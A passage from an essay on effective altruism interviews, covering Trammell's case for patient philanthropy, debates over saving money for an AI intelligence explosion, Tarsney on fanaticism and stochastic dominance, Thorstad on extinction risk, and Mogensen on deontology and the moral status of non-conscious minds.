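Trammell offered a rule of thumb for all the patient donors to a cause taken together. If every doubling of their annual spending adds the same amount of good, and the present is an ordinary time, the share of their assets they spend each year should equal the yearly risk of losing those assets, whether through extinction, theft or drift, so a 1% risk would call for spending 1%. He estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5%, which seemed to him a little high. On a pool of $10 billion, the difference between spending 1% and 5% is $400 million a year.

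A single small fund can wait longer, because its spending barely changes what the next dollar achieves. Trammell gave two rough estimates when he answered listeners' questions after the episode. If a patient donor and one with ordinary impatience are the only funders of a narrow cause, and they start with equal sums, the patient donor should begin spending after about fifty years. A fund meant to raise human consumption in general should wait until it owns a large fraction of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years.

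At Trammell's own figure of a 0.5% chance of failure each year, a fund has a 78% chance of surviving for fifty years but less than a 1% chance of surviving for a thousand. Trammell admitted that a fund meant to last a thousand years would probably fail before then, but maintained that waiting still had the highest expected welfare. A donor who would rather not stake everything on a chance of less than 1% has good reason to spend much earlier, even if they agree with the rest of his argument.

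The interview appeared just as COVID-19 was spreading. Trammell thought patient donors probably should not spend on the pandemic. He expected most of the damage to come within a few years, and he thought governments and other donors were already willing to pay for whatever might help. He wanted patient donors to wait until they were rich enough to do more about similar crises, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects.

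Trammell was fairly tentative about all of this. He said there was perhaps a one in three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended less saving. He also said that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if we should care less about people simply because they live later. The research had not changed his own giving, because he had been putting his charitable money into an investment fund since high school.

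### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, put the idea into practice in 2021 by starting a fund with $1 million. According to the fund's web page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it will become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. Trammell and Eva Vivalt sit on its management committee.

In November 2026 the fund held $3,249,320. Growing at 5% a year with no new donations, it would take about 70 years to reach $100 million, so for now its growth depends much more on persuading donors than on compound interest. It makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1% of its assets, to keep its staff in practice. The page lists three grants from 2023 to 2025, totalling just under $10,000. The most recent was $5,393 to METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own.

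Founders Pledge credits Trammell's research on timing with inspiring its own work on patient giving. It doesn't mention the podcast, though the episode may have helped to find supporters.

### Trammell on AI, and a new argument for saving

In the 2020 interview, Trammell made an exception for AI. He agreed that if AI was going to transform society within about a decade, donors had an important but brief opportunity and should spend a lot now. If the transformation was further away, he found the answer unclear, since AI might also make investments more productive and help institutions keep to their founders' aims.

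Most of his later interviews have been about AI. In 2021 he discussed his working paper with the economist Anton Korinek, on how AI could affect growth and jobs, on Hear This Idea. In October 2025, by then at Stanford, he told the research group Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity", because new goods change what wealth is worth to people. He had made a related point in his 279-year example, when he speculated that future inventions might keep money useful even to the very rich.

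In March 2026 he appeared on *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill now works. He argued that the economist Thomas Piketty, who predicted runaway inequality, was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. If machines can do all work, income goes mainly to owners of capital, and inheritance matters much more. That would strengthen one of his reasons for saving, that patient investors gradually come to own more of the world. The published summaries of these interviews don't list the timing of donations as a topic, so the exception he made for AI in 2020 is still the best guide to his view.

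In July 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discussed whether to give now or later in an episode of Forethought's podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period of extremely rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Davidson argued that donors who expect one could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing, and should spend most of it during the explosion, when charities could expand by using AI workers instead of finding and training people. In 2020 MacAskill had doubted that the pivotal moment was now, but in this episode he recommended that donors save for one he expects soon. His advice follows Trammell's reasoning but shortens the wait from centuries to years.

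Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from a charity that runs funding programmes, reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30–50%. Its main argument concerns other donors, many of whom hold shares in AI companies that they haven't yet been able to sell. If a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year waits until it has grown to $10 billion, everyone else's AI shares will have grown tenfold too. Total giving might then be $1 trillion a year, which would reduce the donor's share from 50% to 1%.

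This is a serious problem for the argument from compound returns. Trammell's patient investor gains a larger share of wealth because other people are impatient, but here the other donors hold the same shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that new money could crowd out donors who wait. They would have to show that AI workers will create good uses for money about as fast as the money grows.

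Manifund adds that new organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, so donors who want good options in 2029 should start funding them now. MacAskill similarly worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. Wiblin raised a version of this concern in 2020, using the example of a building whose top floor can't be built before the ground floor. Trammell thought this constraint made little difference over centuries, but it matters much more when the wait is only three years.

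The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. A commenter on the forum copy of *Contra MacAskill* quoted him saying that the money would come too late, because by then we will be dead, have lost, or be winning with plenty of funding. Another reader traced the disagreement to MacAskill's view that, if humanity survives, the possible futures still differ enormously in value. Someone who believes this has more reason to keep money to influence which future we get, while someone mainly worried about extinction should spend before the danger arrives. MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who probably made up most of Trammell's audience in 2020.

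## Tarsney, Mogensen and Thorstad on doubts about the longtermist case (2021–2025)

Greaves's case for the far future and Trammell's thousand-year fund both depend on small chances of enormous benefits. Christian Tarsney asked whether we have to take such chances, and David Thorstad argued that the benefits are much smaller than longtermists assume. Andreas Mogensen asked what people should do if they think morality involves more than good outcomes.

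### Fanaticism

Tarsney's May 2021 interview starts with a puzzle about time. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether they had three hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour later today. Most people hope it was yesterday, although that means more pain. Tarsney told Wiblin and Harris that this preference, called future bias, is surprisingly hard to justify. He and colleagues in Sydney had found that people care more about past pain when they imagine being able to affect it, though still less than about future pain.

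The conversation then turned to fanaticism, the willingness to give up a very good outcome that is certain for a tiny chance of an enormously better one. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, formally defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some larger good such that having that chance of it is better than having the smaller good for certain.

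In Tarsney's example, a safe option guarantees that a trillion people will live happily over the history of the universe. A gamble will almost certainly produce a trillion people in hellish suffering, but has a 1 in 10^100 chance of letting you create as many happy people as you choose. If you want to maximise the expected number of happy people, you should gamble, because you can always choose a large enough number.

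Tarsney described an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that leads to fanaticism without assuming that we should maximise expected value. It seems reasonable to accept a 1% cut in the probability of a good outcome if the outcome becomes sufficiently better. But after about 2,100 such trades, someone who always accepts them will have exchanged a certain good outcome for a less than one in a billion chance of a better one.

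Tarsney found the arguments for fanaticism only moderately compelling. He thought many effective altruists misunderstood expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. It requires us to maximise the expectation of some function that rises with the amount of good. But that function can level off, so extra happy people add less when many already exist. Wiblin found it intuitive that twice as much happiness is twice as good. Tarsney replied that even if it is, we need not prefer a 51% chance of the doubled outcome to a certainty of the original.

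### Tarsney's alternative

Tarsney was attracted to the view, which he called "weird and crazy", that rationality only requires us to avoid stochastically dominated options. An option is stochastically dominated if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the second gives any chance of $2, so the second dominates, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads.

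On its own, this rule is far too permissive. It would allow someone to save one life for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving 100. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, addresses this with what he calls background uncertainty. Our choices only add to the value that exists anyway, in the past or in distant galaxies, and we have very little idea how much of it there is. Once we include this uncertainty, many options with a higher expected value become dominant.

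An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Compare a sure gain of 10 with a 1% chance of 2,000, which has an expected value of 20. Suppose the background value follows a Laplace distribution, which here peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The larger its scale, the more slowly it falls. The table gives the probability that the total, including the background value, reaches each of two targets. The last column is for a one-in-a-million chance of 20 million, which also has an expected value of 20.

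| Scale of background | Target | Sure 10 | 1% chance of 2,000 | One-in-a-million chance of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 50.10% | 50.16% | 50.00% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 41.02% | 41.12% | 40.94% |
| 100 | 0 | 54.76% | 50.50% | 50.00% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 0.002% |

With a scale of 5,000, the 1% gamble does better than the sure gain at both targets, and it does so at every other target too. The sure gain makes the difference only if the background lies within 10 units below the target. The gamble makes the difference if the background lies within 2,000 units below it and the 1% chance comes up. Across any stretch of 2,000 units, the probability density never drops below 67% of its highest value there. The comparison is therefore at worst:

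0.01 × 2,000 × 0.67 ≈ 13.4, against 10

With a scale of 100, the density falls so quickly that most of the 2,000 units contain almost no probability. The sure gain gives a better chance of reaching zero and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 1,000, so neither dominates and either choice is rational. For this pair of options, the gamble starts to dominate at a scale of about 1,250.

Even with a scale of 5,000, the one-in-a-million chance does not dominate the sure gain. It is better at a target of a million but worse at both targets in the table, and it would need a scale of about 12.5 million to dominate. With a scale of 5,000, no prize is large enough to make a gamble compulsory if the chance of winning is below about 0.2%. This is because the sure 10 lowers the probability of falling short of zero by 0.2% of its original value, and a gamble can't lower it by a larger fraction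 than its chance of winning.

So Tarsney's rule agrees with expected value in ordinary cases and leaves us free to depart from it in extreme ones. The shape of the background matters as well as its size. If it followed a normal distribution, whose tails thin out faster, the 1% gamble would never dominate, however wide the distribution was. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2023) identified exactly when background risk can create dominance. They also proved that, with plausible amounts of such risk, nobody can respect dominance, take the background into account and still be averse to small risks. This makes Tarsney's rule more demanding than it first appears, since many people turn down small bets that favour them.

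### What this means for longtermists

Suppose someone could lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion or one in a trillion by devoting their career to it. If survival might lead to 10^52 happy lives, the expected value of that work is still astronomical. But if our background uncertainty has a scale of about 10^20 lives, the rule only requires us to treat survival as roughly that good. Tarsney said that this person might then be free to work on global poverty instead.

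Wiblin objected that the universe may contain many other civilisations, and that we don't know how valuable they are. Tarsney agreed that the background uncertainty could be many orders of magnitude larger than everything humanity might achieve. In that case, we might be required to take even the long shot. He said that in practice the answer "depends delicately on the numbers", which gives little help to someone choosing a career.

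Some philosophers told Tarsney that his theory gave the right answers for the wrong reason, since nobody who turns down a long shot is thinking about distant galaxies. He thought people's actual reasons were more closely connected to his theory than this suggests. People who maximise expected value on small bets may do so partly because they face many other uncertainties about money, and those uncertainties make the policy very likely to pay off over a lifetime.

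A more worrying objection comes from the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's paper *In defence of fanaticism*, which argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let their decisions depend on distant events they can't affect, and may have to make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more. Tarsney's theory has the first feature by design. Oddly, it also requires the 1% gamble in the example with a scale of 5,000, even though we would be free to take the sure 10 if we learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains, whatever the amount.

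The theory also assumes that the background is independent of our choice and its outcome. This may not hold for someone who is unsure whether insects are conscious. If they are, a project to help insects does more good, and the rest of the universe probably also contains more happiness or suffering than we thought.

Wiblin told listeners that the episode might contain "a real solution" to fanaticism. Effective altruists had mixed reactions. A forum post, *Layman's summary of resolving Pascallian decision problems*, explained that under extreme uncertainty about the universe, a long shot can be "in some sense guaranteed" to beat the sure thing. This holds only if the uncertainty is large enough compared with the prize. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, saw a use for dominance as a backup when expected values fail, as they can with infinite outcomes. But he thought it absurd to replace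 expected value completely, and suspected that academic incentives had encouraged this bolder claim.

Tarsney's later paper, "Expected Value, to a Point" (2025), makes the more modest claim that anyone who respects stochastic dominance must follow expected value in most ordinary choices, but may depart from it when the choice depends on tiny probabilities. This version of the argument is better because people who accept stricter rules of rational choice than dominance can use it too.

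### How long humanity can expect to last

Thorstad had a different objection, that the expected benefits of preventing extinction are far smaller than longtermists say. When Pierson and Gibert asked him in *#18 David Thorstad* how he had become one of the best-known critics of effective altruism, he said it began as a normal job. In 2020 he took a postdoctoral post at GPI, and his contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He admired the movement's work on poverty and global health, but thought it was turning to something less effective and less well supported by evidence when it focused on the far future.

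Thorstad thinks that when longtermists estimate the value of preventing extinction, they confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century. A project that lowers the risk only in this century leaves the risk in every later century unchanged.

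Longtermists often believe that the risk is high now, and Thorstad objects that they ignore what this background risk would do to the value of the future if it continued. Suppose that the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries is:

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4

If we could remove this century's risk completely, it would be:

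1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5

The gain is one century. It would also be one century if the constant risk were 1%, since the expected future would rise from 99 centuries to 100. So believing that the world is very dangerous isn't by itself a reason to think preventing extinction is more valuable.

This changes the earlier comparison with bed nets, which saved 200 lives for a million dollars. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century and ten billion people live in each century, spending the same money to lower that risk by one in ten billion is worth only five lives (10^10 × 5 × 1/10^10), not 100,000.

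The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one, humanity can expect to last another million centuries if it survives this one, and the same million dollars is worth a million lives. Even with a credence of one in a thousand in this hypothesis, the donation would be worth about 1,000 lives, five times as much as the bed nets.

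Thorstad considers the hypothesis one of the most speculative ideas in effective altruism, because the risk would have to fall by many orders of magnitude and stay there. Supporters point out that a species living on many planets would be harder to wipe out. That seems right for asteroids, but a hostile AI could presumably travel between planets too. Someone can reasonably put the chance of such a fall above one in a thousand, but they need a reason to expect it, and an estimate of today's risk doesn't provide one.

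Tarsney had made a similar point in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* (2019). In a model with a constant yearly chance of extinction, he found that work on existential risk still beat a short-term alternative if that chance was below about two in 10,000. That is about 2% per century, a tenth of the risk in the example above. He told Wiblin and Harris that an unavoidable risk of 1% a year would make the benefits of this work trivial, but that a small credence in a safer, expanding civilisation was enough to restore them. He worried that the longtermist case might then depend on very small probabilities, which raises the problem of fanaticism again.

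Thorstad does not think all longtermist projects are bad. He praised effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19, and thought preventing them was worthwhile even without considering the far future. But he said that campaigns about existential risk from AI had caused a backlash against all AI regulation and drawn attention away from problems like fraud and deepfake pornography. Pierson was not convinced, because she saw plenty of support for work on those problems, including many academic jobs in AI ethics.

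### Effective altruism without consequentialism

Tarsney and Thorstad mostly discussed how much good an action does, while Mogensen, in the 2022 80,000 Hours interview, discussed how much that should matter. He leans towards deontology, on which rights, promises and special ties matter as well as outcomes. But in 2010 he was also among the first people to promise a tenth of their income to effective charities.

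Mogensen saw no conflict between the two. A deontologist need only deny that doing good is the sole source of moral reasons, and can still think we have very strong duties to help others. He rejected Kant's principle that we should act only in ways that everyone could, because on some readings it would forbid aiming to give more to charity than the average person. He preferred the view of W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who thought several separate considerations make acts right or wrong.

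He rejected consequentialism mainly because of our intuitions about cases such as Judith Thomson's transplant example, in which a surgeon could save five people dying of organ failure by killing a healthy young man and giving them his organs. Utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should do it if there are no further bad effects, but most people think it would violate the man's right not to be killed. Someone who agrees can still choose charities and careers by how much good they do, because these choices rarely involve killing anyone. But they must allow exceptions to "do as much good as possible", as 80,000 Hours does.

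There is more disagreement about how to add up benefits to different people. Mogensen asked whether we should save one person from an early death or give any number of other people one lick of a lollipop each. On the standard utilitarian view, enough licks outweigh the life, but many deontologists think no number of licks could. A common reply is that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such large numbers because nobody can imagine them. Mogensen has argued against this reply in the paper "Against Large Number Scepticism".

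A stronger reply resembles Beckstead and Thomas's argument. It seems better to save a thousand people from losing both legs than to save one from death, and better to save a million people from losing one leg than to save those thousand from losing two. Continuing in small steps, we eventually conclude that enough lollipop licks are better than saving one person from death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "better" carries over from each step to the next.

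Whether limits on adding up small benefits weaken the case for longtermism depends on whether we consider the benefits before or after we know how things turn out. If we consider them after, future people stand to gain or lose whole lives, so the limits might not matter. But before we know the outcome, each future person in the million-dollar example gets only a one in ten billion chance of a life, which may be worth less to them than a lollipop. A deontologist who refuses to add up such tiny chances could choose the bed nets, which give each child a much larger chance of survival.

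This objection to longtermism has a consequence that is hard to accept. A vaccine that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million would save about 60 lives in a country of 60 million, but each person would gain very little. If it is wrong to add these gains together, we should save one identified patient instead of vaccinating the country. Most people would probably rather add up the chances, but doing so means giving up the objection.

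### The paralysis argument

Mogensen had also written a paper with MacAskill that raises a problem for deontologists. MacAskill explained the argument to Wiblin and Harris in 2020 using the example of a box of dice that pays you $10 every time you shake it. An even number saves somebody's life and an odd number kills somebody else. Most people think it would be wrong to shake the box.

MacAskill argued that we do much the same whenever we leave the house. Driving to the cinema to use a free ticket affects who is born, as does going back to the coffee shop for a dollar. About 1.3% of people die in car crashes, so over the next century some of the people born as a result will cause crashes that kill people who would otherwise have lived, while other crashes will not happen. In expectation the drive saves as many people as it kills, perhaps hundreds of each. But many deontologists believe causing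 harm is worse than allowing it and that harms count for more than equal benefits, which seems to imply that they should stay at home.

They could answer that the careless drivers are responsible for the deaths, not the person who went to the cinema. That fits how we usually assign blame, but it doesn't account for deaths that don't involve anyone else's bad choices, such as those from infections that people pass on without knowing. MacAskill also considered defining "action" so that leaving the house doesn't count as one, and giving up the idea that harms matter more than benefits.

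MacAskill was most optimistic about a rule that an act can't be wrong if everyone it affects would approve or not mind beforehand. Going to see a film doesn't raise anyone's chance of dying in a crash, so the rule permits it. But it also seems to permit shaking the box, provided nobody can tell in advance who will live or die. The six people in the transplant case might all agree to the killing if they didn't yet know which of them would be healthy, since it would raise each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. MacAskill acknowledged that the rule brings deontologists closer to consequentialism than they may expect. He also suggested that deontologists could make up for the harm by devoting their lives to the long-term future, though few of them are likely to find that satisfying.

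### Minds without consciousness

In December 2025 Mogensen returned to the 80,000 Hours Podcast to discuss with Zershaaneh Qureshi whether a being can matter morally without being conscious. In its simple form, his argument is that anything we can benefit or harm deserves some moral concern, that on one influential theory we benefit someone by fulfilling their desires, and that desires may not require consciousness. Some AI systems might therefore matter even if they aren't conscious. Mogensen didn't quite accept this version. If a desire is only a motive to act, a company can have one, and someone who drags themselves to a boring meeting is doing what they most want. He thought the desires that matter probably involve emotion, and was unsure whether emotions can be unconscious. A driver whose steering fails, for example, may notice only afterwards that they were terrified. Qureshi pointed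 out that the driver is a conscious being with an unnoticed feeling, so the example doesn't show that something never conscious could feel fear.

The last third of the interview is about whether suffering should count for much more than happiness, and whether human extinction might then be good. If no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, a longer future may be worse than a short one, however many good lives it contains. When Qureshi asked whether having to choose between two horrible conclusions meant that they were on the wrong track, Mogensen said it was a sign that they were doing philosophy. Longtermists can't dismiss this argument as easily as Thorstad's, because it gets stronger if the future is larger and safer. But even someone who accepts it would have to consider that wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, with nobody to help them.
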